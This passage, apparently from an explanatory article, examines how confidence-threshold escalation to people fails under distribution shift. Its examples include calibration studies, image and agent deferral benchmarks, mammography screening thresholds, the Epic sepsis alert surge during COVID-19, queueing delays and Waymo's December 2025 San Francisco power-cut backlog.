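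For the one-year range, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, when the true figure was 9.6%. For the twenty-year range, it averaged 80.5%, when the true figure was 92.0%. The researchers also measured how fast overconfidence grew with difficulty, expressed as a slope. A slope of 0 means roughly that confidence falls as fast as the achievable accuracy, and a slope of 1 that it doesn't fall at all. Claude Haiku 3, a small model from 2024, had a slope of 0.996. The six ordinary chat models averaged 0.73, and the five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, averaged 0.17. All 11 models date from 2024 and 2025, so current reasoning models may do even better, at least on questions whose difficulty is this obvious.

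Overconfidence leads to accepted errors only when it raises scores above the threshold. An average confidence of 34% is far too high for the one-year questions, but a threshold of 0.90 would still escalate most of them.

### Why a correction fitted on clean data may not transfer

The usual fix for an overconfident network is temperature scaling, which divides all its logits by a single number $T$ chosen on the calibration set. Suppose that, on clean data, answers with a raw confidence of 0.95 are right 90% of the time. A confidence of 0.95 corresponds to a logit gap of 2.94 and 0.90 to a gap of 2.20, so the right temperature is 2.94/2.20 = 1.34. If answers with the same raw confidence are right only 70% of the time after a shift, the gap should be 0.85, which requires a temperature of about 3.5. With $T$ still at 1.34, the system reports 0.90 for these answers, and a confidence threshold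 of 0.85 accepts all of them even though 30% are wrong.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested how well such corrections work when inputs change. They trained image classifiers on clean pictures and tested them on pictures with 16 kinds of damage, such as blur, each at five strengths. They also trained a model to predict clicks on adverts and replaced a growing share of its input categories with random ones. The table gives expected calibration error across the damaged versions of each image dataset. CIFAR-10 has small photographs in ten categories, and ImageNet has larger photographs in a thousand.

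| Data | Measure | No correction | Temperature scaling | Ensemble of ten networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10 | worst quarter starts at | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet | median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.032 |
| ImageNet | worst quarter starts at | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.053 |
| Adverts | median | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.100 |
| Adverts | worst quarter starts at | 0.135 | 0.149 | 0.141 |

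Temperature scaling improved calibration on damaged photographs, but it still left a calibration gap of at least 18 points in a quarter of the CIFAR-10 versions. On the adverts it made calibration worse. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks worked much better on the photographs, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Making a single network larger did not help.

The same researchers trained classifiers to recognise ten kinds of bacteria from DNA, then mixed in sequences from 60 other kinds. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the predictions with a confidence of 0.9 or more were right. A cascade with a threshold of 0.9 would have had an error rate above 35% on the predictions it accepted.

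Changing the temperature can also change which cases a system escalates first, but only when there are three or more possible answers. Suppose case A has logits of 3, 2 and −10, and case B has logits of 3, 1 and 1. At a temperature of 1 their confidences are 0.73 and 0.79, so the system would escalate A first. At a temperature of 3 they are 0.58 and 0.49, so it would escalate B first. Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, identify this sensitivity to scale as a weakness of softmax scores. They propose scores based on margins between the raw logits, which they found more reliable under moderate shifts. The margin between the top two logits is 1 for A and 2 for B, and changing the temperature cannot reverse that order because it divides every logit by the same number.

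### A mixture of familiar and unfamiliar questions

Text models showed the same weakness early on. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained BERT, a small language model of that period, to answer questions about Wikipedia passages from the SQuAD dataset. They tested it on an equal mix of questions from SQuAD and one of five other question sets. The model answered 81% of the SQuAD questions correctly, but only 18% to 48% of the others.

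The model's average confidence was lower on the unfamiliar questions than on SQuAD, but still too high. Answers with a confidence of 0.6 were right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time on the unfamiliar questions. A threshold just below 0.6 would accept both sets of these answers, despite error rates of about 20% and 55%. The model could answer only 48% of the mixed questions while keeping 80% of its accepted answers correct. Ranking the same answers perfectly by correctness would have allowed 75%.

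The researchers then trained a second, simple model to predict whether the first model was right, using the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the five highest probabilities. Training the second model on examples from SQuAD alone raised the share of questions answered to 54%. Adding examples from one of the other sets (never the one used in the test) raised the share to 56%.

When the test questions all came from SQuAD, or all came from elsewhere, BERT's own confidence ranked the answers nearly as well as this second, trained model did. But a confidence of 0.6 in one group was not comparable to 0.6 in the other. An operator can therefore measure a good AUROC on old and new traffic separately, and still get a poor one on the two together. Since new kinds of cases usually arrive alongside old ones, testing only on a new dataset can make a threshold look safer than it is.

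### Recent measurements on language models

Temperature scaling has the same limits on current language models. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) studied four models tuned on human preferences and found them overconfident under distribution shift, mostly at medium and high confidence. Temperature scaling removed only part of this overconfidence, and accuracy on the highest-confidence answers was still below the stated confidence. The paper's method, which adjusts the model during training, brought confidence much closer to accuracy.

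*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) derives confidence from agreement between a model's answers. When calibrated on some languages and tested on others, this method had a calibration error of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for token probabilities (the probabilities a model gives to the words it writes). One variant, which estimated agreement from the token probabilities, was well calibrated on data like its calibration set. But as with the adverts in 2019, a correction learned on one dataset did harm on another. When the variant was calibrated on one kind of mathematics problem and tested on another, it did worse than the raw token probabilities.

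Training a model to state its confidence more accurately helps, but only partly. *CALIBER* (2026) trains models on mathematics to state their confidence both before and after reasoning. On GPQA (hard science questions) and TriviaQA, models with 7 and 30 billion parameters had lower calibration errors than the best alternative that states only one confidence. The paper still describes calibration on unfamiliar data as challenging, and treats SimpleQA (short factual questions) as a more extreme shift.

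Some overconfidence comes from the chat format rather than the question. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave six models identical answers, presented either as the model's own or as a user's. Confidence was up to 26% higher when the answer appeared to be the model's own. Attributing the model's answer to the user improved calibration by up to 26% without retraining.

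Calibration error alone doesn't give the number of wrong answers a threshold will accept, because that number depends on which scores are too high. Finding it requires measuring the escalation rate together with the accuracy of the whole cascade.

### An image cascade that escalated less as it got worse

*Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (August 2026) reports such measurements. Its cascade escalates an image from a small classifier to a larger one, ResNet-18, when the small model's confidence is below a fixed threshold of 0.7. The researchers trained only on clean images, and they tuned the small model to be confident when right and close to undecided when wrong.

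On clean CIFAR-10 images, the cascade was nearly as accurate as the large model (92.2% against 94.1%), with about 60% of its estimated carbon emissions. The small model alone was right on 75.2% of images. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, the small model's accuracy was only 35.7%, but the cascade reached 74.4% against the large model's 77.1%, with a tenth of the large model's emissions.

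The researchers then degraded the images in two ways. In the first, they applied damage such as noise, blur, snow or compression at one of five fixed strengths. In the second, they turned each image into a sequence of 30 gradually degrading frames. They found three different failures.

| Failure | Where it appeared | Could the large model still help? |
|---|---|---|
| The small model's confidence stops separating right answers from wrong ones | CIFAR-10 with fixed noise | Yes. It was right on 84% of images at the mildest noise, against 67% for the small model. |
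| Both models fail | CIFAR-100 with severe noise | No. Both were right on fewer than 10% of images. |
| Escalation falls while predictions look steady | Gradual degradation, both datasets | Probably, but it received fewer images. |

Noise on CIFAR-10 roughly halved routing quality, from 0.686 to 0.35 on a scale where 0 is random escalation and 1 is ideal. Cascade accuracy fell to between 38% and 58%, depending on noise strength. The paper estimates that poor routing lost about 19 points of accuracy that the large model could have recovered. That estimate is doubtful because the cascade's best accuracy under noise, 58%, is lower than the 67% the paper reports for the small model alone under the mildest noise. A cascade can do worse than both of its models only if it escalates the wrong images more often than random escalation would, which is hard to reconcile with a routing score of 0.35.

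No threshold would have made the cascade accurate on CIFAR-100 under severe noise. Escalating every image would only have replaced one set of wrong answers with another, while using more compute. Such a system needs a different last tier, such as a person, or a way to reject damaged images.

Gradual degradation produced the pattern that is hardest to notice:

| | Clean | Gradually degraded |
|---|---|---|
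| CIFAR-10 accuracy | 92.2% | 80–85% |
| CIFAR-10 escalation rate | 50.5% | 34–39% |
| CIFAR-100 accuracy | 74.4% | 51–59% |
| CIFAR-100 escalation rate | 78.7% | 59–62% |

For every 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the number of wrong final answers rose from 780 to between 1,500 and 2,000, while the number sent to the large model fell from 5,050 to between 3,400 and 3,900. The small model's confidence was above 0.7 more often on images that the cascade as a whole handled worse. This matches the case in the earlier two-by-two table where the escalation rate changes and calibration fails, but here the rate fell, which saves money.

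Under simulated weather, the cascade also changed its answer between consecutive frames 67% less often on CIFAR-10 and 76% less often on CIFAR-100. An operator who took steadier answers and less computation as signs of good performance would have concluded that the system was improving.

### How much small image models reveal about language models

The figures from the image cascade do not predict how a cascade of language models would behave. The image classifiers are tiny by current standards and were trained on clean pictures in a handful of categories. Language models are trained on far more varied material, so a new topic or a misspelled question differs less from their training data than a noisy photograph does from the clean pictures used to train an image classifier. Their confidence scores also come from other sources, including stated percentages and the judgement of a second model.

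The same failure can occur in language models, because any cascade that uses only the first tier's score will escalate less when that score rises, even if accuracy hasn't improved. Image classifiers and language models also share part of the cause. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) applied one training change to image classifiers and to Llama3-8B, a language model it fine-tuned on easy science questions. The change gave lower calibration error than most alternatives on damaged images, and good calibration when the language model moved to harder and different question sets. For language models, the calibration results above make it likely that confidence falls too little under a shift, but they don't establish that the escalation rate falls. An operator can check whether it does by degrading a calibration set in steps and plotting the escalation rate against accuracy.

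### A confidence rule and a detector on unfamiliar rivers

A system can also escalate inputs because they look unfamiliar, regardless of the model's confidence. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) compares this approach with a confidence rule on a model that predicts dangerous days for salmon. The model uses weather and river flow to predict whether the Columbia River at The Dalles, in the north-western United States, is warmer than 18°C, which can harm migrating fish. The illustrative costs are 100 units for missing a dangerous day, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for asking an expert to review a day.

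On its own river the model was right on 92.7% of days, and the confidence rule had the lowest total cost of any policy, 0.416 per day, while escalating 31.0% of days. A learned rule that combined six signs of uncertainty ranked the errors slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.889 against 0.869, but it escalated 44.0% of days and had a total cost of 0.567 per day. The better ranking did not lower the total cost because choosing when to escalate required very precise probabilities. When the model predicts a safe day, escalation is worthwhile as soon as the risk of error exceeds 1/100, and the researchers had only 1,195 cases for learning to estimate a 1% risk.

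They then applied the same model, without retraining, to ten other river stations. Its error rate rose from 7.3% at the original station to between 33.6% and 82.8%. The confidence rule escalated between 8.2% and 35.6% of days, so even the highest escalation rate was barely above the rate at the original station. At the worst station, the model was wrong on 82.8% of days and the rule escalated no more than 35.6%, so at least 47% of all days had wrong predictions that were accepted.

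The detector measures how far a case lies from the centre of the training data, allowing for how the input variables normally vary together (the Mahalanobis distance). It flags any case farther out than 95% of the training cases and treats the model's risk of error on it as at least 50%. Accepting a flagged case therefore has an expected loss of at least 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which exceeds that of a review, so the system escalates it.

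| Policy | Days escalated at the ten stations | Cost per day with perfect reviewers | Cheapest at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence rule | 8.2–35.6% | higher than the best policy everywhere | no station |
| Two rules trained on simulated expert decisions | 68.2–80.7% | 0.850–1.354 | two stations |
| Detector | 100% | 1 | eight stations |

The detector flagged every day at every station, at every sensitivity the researchers tried. It did not distinguish a station where the model was wrong a third of the time from one where it was wrong on four days out of five. In effect, it showed that the model was not ready for these rivers. That is useful on the first day at a new site, before anyone has collected labels, but acting on every flag means doing the work by hand until someone recalibrates the model locally.

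The detector's advantage depends on reviewers who never make mistakes. If reviewers are right a fraction $a$ of the time, and a share $p$ of days are dangerous, reviewing every day costs

$$1 + (1-a)\,\bigl(100p + 3(1-p)\bigr).$$

Reviewing everything with reviewers who are 95% accurate would cost 1.15 per day where no days are dangerous and 2.12 where a fifth of them are. Leaving everything to the model cost an average of 1.865 per day across the stations, so reviewing everything could cost more or less than reviewing nothing, depending on the river. The model's average cost is low given its high error rates, which implies that most of its errors were false alarms. Missed dangerous days cannot have averaged more than about 2% of all days.

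The detector's benefit also depends on having enough reviewers. When the researchers fixed the share of days that people reviewed, the system with the detector had to choose among days that were all flagged. With a quota of 50% and reviewers who were 95% accurate, its cost was 1.773, almost the same as the confidence rule's 1.778. With a quota of 30%, one of the rules trained on simulated expert decisions had the lowest cost, at 1.694. With reviewers who were only 80% accurate, neither the detector nor the confidence rule had the lowest cost at any quota.

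Liang and colleagues give a more general reason to distinguish detecting unfamiliar inputs from detecting mistakes. A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would still accept the model's mistakes on familiar ones, and would escalate unfamiliar inputs that the model gets right. In most of the question sets in the experiment by Kamath and colleagues, the model answered more than 40% of the unfamiliar questions correctly, and escalating them all would have discarded those answers. Losing correct answers mattered less on the rivers, because the model was so often wrong and an error was much worse than a review.

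### Learned escalation rules on damaged medical images

An operator can train a model to decide when to escalate instead of thresholding a confidence score. Jitkrittum and colleagues' trained rule performed better than a confidence threshold when the mix of image categories changed. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, found the reverse when image quality deteriorated. They compared two trained rules with five uncertainty scores on about 101,000 retinal photographs, 3% of which showed glaucoma. They added noise or blur to the test images and checked whether escalating more images raised accuracy on the rest.

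The two learned rules were erratic. One controls the escalation rate through a penalty for escalating, and small changes to the penalty shifted the rate a lot, even on clean images. On damaged images, lowering the penalty sometimes reduced escalation. The other rule learned to escalate mostly images of diseased eyes, whether or not the model was likely to be wrong about them. With noise, accuracy on the images it accepted fell at every escalation rate, so the rule was sending experts cases the model could handle and keeping ones it could not.

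SWAG was the best of the uncertainty scores. It draws several versions of a network from the weights the network passed through during training and measures how much they disagree. On noisy images, escalating more cases still improved accuracy only with SWAG and one other method. The other method gave such small uncertainty values that choosing a threshold would be impractical. Most of the scores bunched near complete certainty, and a small change in the threshold sometimes sent every image to the expert.

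Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network and measures how much its answers vary, scored worst. Ovadia and colleagues had found it among the better methods on damaged photographs. The results may differ because of where dropout was applied. Wundram and Baumgartner used it only near the end of the network. In a similar setup in the 2019 study, with dropout only before the last layer, it did worse on shifted photographs than using no special method.

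The study covers one disease and two learned rules, so it doesn't settle which approach is better. Jitkrittum and colleagues had also seen learned rules fail, even without a shift. In one test, a very small network, with layers of 64 and 16 units, fitted its training cases closely but did poorly on new ones. Kamath and colleagues' second model did best when its training included some unfamiliar questions. A learned rule can pick up whatever signs separated right from wrong answers in its training data, but those signs help after a shift only if they still separate the two.

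Wundram and Baumgartner also tested the models on photographs from a camera not in the original dataset. None of the models classified these well enough for a meaningful comparison of escalation methods.

### Agents that ask an expert for help

Agents face a harder version of the problem because they must decide at every step whether to carry on. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for this called YRC-Bench, with 19 environments that include mazes, video games and robot-arm tasks. An agent that has mastered the training version of a task moves to an unfamiliar version, where it can hand control to an expert and later take it back. Each step under the expert's control carries a penalty equal to a set share of the average reward.

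The agent never encounters the expert or the new environment before the test, so the researchers simulated both to choose a threshold. They trained a weaker copy of the agent on fewer tasks, used the original agent as its expert, and chose the threshold that worked best for this pair. The weaker copy struggles with the training tasks much as the real agent will struggle with the new ones. Choosing thresholds using the actual test conditions hardly improved results in most environments, so the simulation was a good substitute. The method requires a rough estimate of how badly the agent will do after the shift, and the researchers left out environments where they could not reproduce that drop in performance.

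None of the 23 methods came first in more than 3 of the 19 environments. Several methods are close variants that split wins among themselves, so the methods look more evenly matched than they are. A more telling result is that asking for help at random, with a probability chosen in the same rehearsal, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. This means those methods' scores were a poor guide to when asking for help was worthwhile.

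Confidence scores clearly beat a detector of unfamiliar inputs in 10 of the 19 environments. The detector had won on the rivers by escalating everything, but the benchmark averages results over a range of penalties for asking for help, and at the highest penalty an agent that always asks earns about zero reward.

To find out what limited the methods, the researchers trained a neural network to decide when to ask, training it directly in the test environments with the expert present. A deployed agent could not do this, but the result gives an idea of what is achievable. The network did substantially better than the practical methods in 10 of the 19 environments. Better thresholds had hardly helped, so the simple rules themselves were limiting the methods. The experts were programs, and asking them always carried the same penalty. Danesh and colleagues caution that people are less consistent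 and that the burden of interrupting them varies.

The researchers also varied this network's inputs. In 15 of the 19 environments, it did better when its inputs included direct observations of the environment than when they were only the agent's internal signals or action probabilities. The researchers suggest that an agent trained only to do a task alone may not develop signals that make it easy for another system to detect when the agent needs help.

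## What has happened when deployed systems sent people too many cases?

Breast screening in Scotland, sepsis alerts in American hospitals and driverless taxis in San Francisco are three well-documented examples of systems that required more human attention than people could give. The Scottish example was a test on old mammograms, so it affected no one's care, but the other two happened in live use. The two medical systems score risk, so they send a case to a person when its score is above the threshold.

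### A threshold that would have recalled half of all women

In British breast screening, two people read each mammogram, and the service recalls women with suspicious images for further tests. Researchers in Aberdeen tested how a commercial program called Mia would have read 55,916 screenings from the Grampian region between April 2016 and March 2019. Mia gives each screening a score from 0 to 1, and its vendor, Kheiron Medical Technologies, had set the recall threshold at 0.1117.

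Mia ranked the screenings well, with an AUROC of 0.95. But at the vendor's threshold it would have recalled 47.7% of the women, compared with the 5.0% the service had recalled. Only one in 61 of Mia's recalls would have been a woman with a cancer that the service found. The vendor had trained Mia on images from several manufacturers' machines, including those of Hologic, which made all five of Grampian's machines, but no one had evaluated it on this Hologic model, the Selenia Dimensions.

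The vendor then set a new threshold for the site, which required a labelled sample of 16,204 screenings. The sample included 200 women with confirmed cancer, 4,000 who were still free of it at a follow-up three years later, and 8,000 whose negative results had not been confirmed this way.

Using the new threshold of 0.2938, the researchers noticed that the monthly recall rate on four of the machines jumped at a certain date, which differed from machine to machine. The image files recorded each machine's software version, and the jumps coincided with an upgrade from version 1.7 to 1.8, while Mia itself had not changed. Monthly recall ranged from 8.3% to 13.2% before the upgrade and from 23.8% to 38.6% after it.

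The staggered dates make it unlikely that a change in the women attending caused the jumps. The human readers also had no trouble with the new images. The first reader's monthly recall rate ranged from 3.8% to 6.9% before the upgrade and from 2.5% to 7.9% after it.

The vendor solved the problem with two thresholds, 0.2712 for images from the old software and 0.4319 for images from the new. The newer images included so few cancers that the researchers had to supply 35 more. The table gives results for the 45,444 screenings that the vendor had not used for calibration.

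| | Recall rate | Cancers flagged, of 303 | Sensitivity (share of cancers flagged) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia, vendor's threshold | 48.3% | 298 | 98.3% |
| Mia, one threshold per software version | 13.0% | 277 | 91.4% |
| First human reader | 5.4% | 261 | 86.1% |

The two thresholds would have avoided 16,033 recalls, including 21 of women with cancer. Mia would still have exceeded the 9% recall rate that the British programme accepts, but the vendor intends it to work alongside a human reader, who would overrule some of its recalls.

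The upgrade changed the machines' software in several ways, and the test could not show which change raised Mia's scores. The test also covered only one program in one region. Still, if Mia had been in routine use with a single threshold, its recall rate would have roughly tripled because another company updated the machines' software.

### Later tests of screening software

A similar shift appeared in London when a different program ran on live cases. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, first tested Google's system on 115,973 past screenings, where it would have recalled 6.5% of women, compared with 5.5% for the first reader. In the winter of 2023–24 they ran it at 12 sites belonging to two screening services, where it scored each new mammogram without affecting the women's care.

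The researchers had set the thresholds using mammograms from about eight years earlier. After two weeks they did not yet know which women had cancer, so they compared the system's recall rate with the first reader's. They wanted a gap of no more than 2 percentage points but found gaps of 7 or more.

| | Service 1: system | Service 1: first reader | Service 2: system | Service 2: first reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
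| First two weeks | 11.3% | 3.8% | 12.3% | 5.3% |
| After new thresholds | 6.7% | 4.7% | 10.0% | 4.7% |

New thresholds narrowed the gap to 2 points at one service but left it above 5 points at the other. The system still ranked cases as well as it had on the old data, with an AUROC of 0.98 in both.

Kelly and colleagues attribute the shift partly to newer machines. In their older data, the system recalled 10.9% of women screened on the Selenia Dimensions, the model used in Grampian, and 6.3% of those screened on its predecessor. Two systems from different companies therefore recalled unexpectedly many women on the same model of machine. Human readers had also become less likely to recall women since 2016, which widened the gap without any change in the system's scores.

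The trial lasted about eight weeks and included only 73 cancers among 9,266 cases, so it can't establish how many additional cancers would be missed with the new thresholds. Recall rates for both people and the program also varied widely from week to week, which makes a gradual drift hard to spot.

When a screening programme uses several kinds of machine, a single threshold can send people too many cases from one machine and too few from another. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran ProFound AI on 22,673 Swiss mammograms. The program scores each mammogram from 0 to 100, and the best single threshold was 23. The researchers then chose a separate threshold for each machine.

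| Machine | Flagged at 23 | Cancers missed at 23 | Own threshold | Flagged at own threshold | Cancers missed at own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 23.5% | 7 of 74 | 37 | 12.9% | 9 of 74 |
| GE | 22.7% | 2 of 21 | 30 | 17.2% | 2 of 21 |
| Philips | 5.0% | 12 of 35 | 16 | 8.4% | 8 of 35 |
| All | 18.6% | 21 of 130 | – | 12.7% | 19 of 130 |

With separate thresholds, the program flagged almost a third fewer mammograms and caught two more cancers. These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose and tested the thresholds on the same mammograms. On the Philips machine, the program still missed 8 of 35 cancers, of which radiologists had missed only 2. Most of the program's training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, according to an executive of the company that makes it. Blum and colleagues conclude that screening programmes may have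 to stop using such software on some machines.

Updates to the screening software can also change scores, but one update tested in Norway would have added little work. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, used two versions of software called Transpara to score 117,709 screenings, all from the same model of machine. The old version gave 10.1% of them the highest score, 10, and the new version gave it to 10.7%. A screening programme that sent those cases for extra review would have had about 5% more to review with the new version. The share of screen-detected cancers with a score of 10 rose from 87.1% to 93.5%.

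Individual scores still changed even though the total stayed steady. Of 200 cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings, 23 rose to a score of 10 with the new version and 24 fell below 10.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026), a review, compared recall rates with and without AI in six studies and found changes ranging from a 21% fall to a 13% rise. It attributes such differences to where the operator sets the threshold and how the service settles disagreements, rather than to the algorithm. The results from Scotland and London fit that explanation, except those from the Philips machine, because no threshold would have made the program rank that machine's images as well as the others.

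### Sepsis alerts in the first wave of COVID-19

In spring 2020, nurses at the University of Michigan's hospital reported that the Epic Sepsis Model was sending them more alerts than they could handle. Many American hospitals used this program to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers who later studied the surge, explains in University of Michigan IHPI's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that the model's score, from 0 to 100, is the percentage chance of sepsis within six hours. Michigan's threshold was 6. Under the cost rule for thresholds, 6 is right if missing a case is about 17 times as bad as responding to an alert (1/0.06).

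Michigan paused the sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) checked the nurses' reports against alert counts from four health systems, using a threshold of 6 and counting at most one alert per patient per day.

| Weeks from first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
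|---|---|---|---|
| 3 before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Same week | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

The share of patients with an alert more than doubled between the third week before the first case and the third week after it. The number of patients fell by 35%, but the number of alerts rose by 43%. In the first week after the first case, the share had already risen, but the number of alerts had fallen slightly, so staff had no extra work yet. The rise was common in large hospitals, and small ones varied more.

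The hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the patients who remained were sicker on average. If none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, their absence alone would have raised the rate to 14%, with the same 953 alerts among 6,634 patients. The rest of the rise, to 21%, came from 410 additional alerts a day, which must reflect sicker patients arriving, higher scores for similar patients, or both.

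Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so they could not tell whether the extra alerts were justified. They also point out that even correct alerts might have been of limited use, because hospitals had designed their responses for bacterial sepsis, and COVID-19 is viral.

Pausing the alerts relieved the nurses, but it also removed the warnings for patients with scores far above 6. Raising the threshold instead would have kept those warnings. The researchers counted alerts only at a threshold of 6, so their figures don't show how high it would have needed to be. The figures also don't show whether any patients were harmed during the pause.

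### How a backlog grows

The nurses' problem was the number of alerts per day rather than the share of patients who triggered one. The insurer in the earlier example has the same problem in its wet autumn, when 860 claims in every 10,000 reach people instead of 210. Suppose it receives 10,000 claims a day and its reviewers can handle 400. The backlog then grows by

$$860 - 400 = 460 \text{ claims a day.}$$

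After ten days, 4,600 claims are waiting, which is more than eleven days' work. When the rain stops and the daily number of new claims falls back to 210, the reviewers can clear only 190 old claims a day on top of the new ones. The backlog therefore takes another 24 days to clear, and the delays last almost five weeks in total.

Delays grow steeply even before the number of cases reaches capacity, because cases arrive unevenly and reviewers can't save idle time from a quiet hour for a busy one. The simplest model treats the team as a single fast reviewer. Cases arrive at random at an average rate $\lambda$, and the reviewer completes them at an average rate $\mu$, with exponentially distributed review times.

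Let $p_n$ be the share of the time when $n$ cases are waiting or under review. In the long run, the number of cases goes from $n$ to $n+1$ as often as it goes back, so

$$\lambda p_n = \mu p_{n+1}.$$

Each $p$ is therefore $\rho = \lambda/\mu$ times the one before it, and the average number of cases works out as $\rho/(1-\rho)$. Dividing this by the arrival rate gives the average time between a case's arrival and its completion:

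$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}.$$

For a team that can handle 400 cases in an eight-hour day, the formula gives these figures:

| Cases per day | Share of capacity | Average cases waiting or under review | Average time to completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 210 | 53% | 1.1 | 2.5 minutes |
| 320 | 80% | 4 | 6 minutes |
| 360 | 90% | 9 | 12 minutes |
| 380 | 95% | 19 | 24 minutes |
| 396 | 99% | 99 | 2 hours |

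Increasing the number of cases from 360 to 380, or less than 6%, doubles the delay. With eight or nine people working in parallel, each review would take longer than in this model, but waiting times would rise just as steeply near capacity. A team already working at 90% of capacity therefore has little room for drift, and an increase in the escalation rate from 1% to 1.3% would take it well past its limit.

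Reviewers can also try to keep up by working faster. To handle 860 claims in the time they used to spend on 400, the insurer's reviewers would have to cut each review from ten minutes to less than five. Suppose this raised their error rate from 5% to 15%. With a review cost of 1 and an error cost of 10, the best confidence threshold would fall from 0.85 to 0.75, because hurried reviews prevent fewer errors. The insurer should therefore escalate fewer claims, even if its model's scores are perfectly calibrated.

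### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the city, programs its vehicles to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a vehicle also requests confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer. This rule has the same effect as a confidence threshold because it sends uncertain cases to a person, although Waymo has not described it as a numerical threshold.

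The number of requests could rise without a change to the software, because dark traffic lights are normally rare and that day vehicles met them at one junction after another. Waymo said in a blog post the following week, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, that its vehicles had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests had created a backlog. Some vehicles stood still at junctions while they waited, which added to the traffic jams.

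Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates driverless taxis. The city replied in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Together the two filings give this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first traffic lights go dark. |
| 14:20 | Firefighters arrive at the burning substation and have to move a Waymo vehicle that is blocking traffic. |
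| 15:00 | City dispatchers begin calling Waymo's hotline for emergency services. |
| 17:00 | Requests to remote assistants rise far above their usual level. |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out, meets a stalled Waymo vehicle and arrives 40 minutes late. |
| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up the removal of vehicles. |
| 18:00–20:00 | The city receives its largest number of reports about driverless vehicles. |

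Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the regulator's definition, the vehicle could not proceed without outside help. Waymo says the count includes ordinary traffic delays, and that in over 96% of cases the vehicle eventually drove on by itself. In the remaining cases, up to 64, someone had to fetch the vehicle.

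Waymo reports no notable problems in the first hours, but Mary Ellen Carroll, who directs the city's emergency management department, told a hearing in March 2026 that problems started almost immediately, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The incident at the substation supports her account, though one blocked road does not mean that the remote assistants already had a backlog.

The overload also spread to city dispatchers, who called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The city counted 42 separate incidents with driverless vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with 6 on the previous Saturday. It thinks the true number was higher, because its staff had more urgent things to do than write reports.

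#### Why the backlog formed

Waymo told the March hearing that it has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. If all of them had been on duty and each request had taken five minutes, which is a guess, they could have answered 840 requests an hour. Seven thousand crossings spread evenly over the eleven hours come to about 640 an hour, so the assistants could have kept up even if every crossing had led to a request. These rough figures suggest that the total number of dark junctions was not the problem by itself. Requests must have bunched together or taken longer than usual, or far fewer assistants must have been available, and they may also have been serving other cities.

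A backlog of this kind can keep growing because a vehicle waiting for an answer blocks the road, and the vehicles behind it may then need help too. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith noticed that some of the stalled taxis were blocking each other. Before Waymo published its explanation, he suggested that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could cause "spiraling delays" beyond those due to a staff shortage. To clear such a jam, assistants may have to free certain vehicles before others, which is difficult if the system treats every request separately.

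Other specialists also saw this as a management problem. In Fortune, Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on self-driving car safety, called it an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the vehicles' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its vehicles had trouble. Waymo told the hearing that it had wanted passengers to reach their destinations and that the power company's estimates for restoring electricity had been too optimistic.

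Missy Cummings, who heads a robotics centre at George Mason University, argued that it was possible to plan for the outage. "California loses power all the time," she said in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), she called for rules on how companies use remote assistance. Waymo's own account partly supports her argument. The company wrote that it had introduced the confirmation requests early on, out of caution, and was only now adapting them to the size of its fleet. The requests had worked in smaller power cuts.

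#### What changed in 2026

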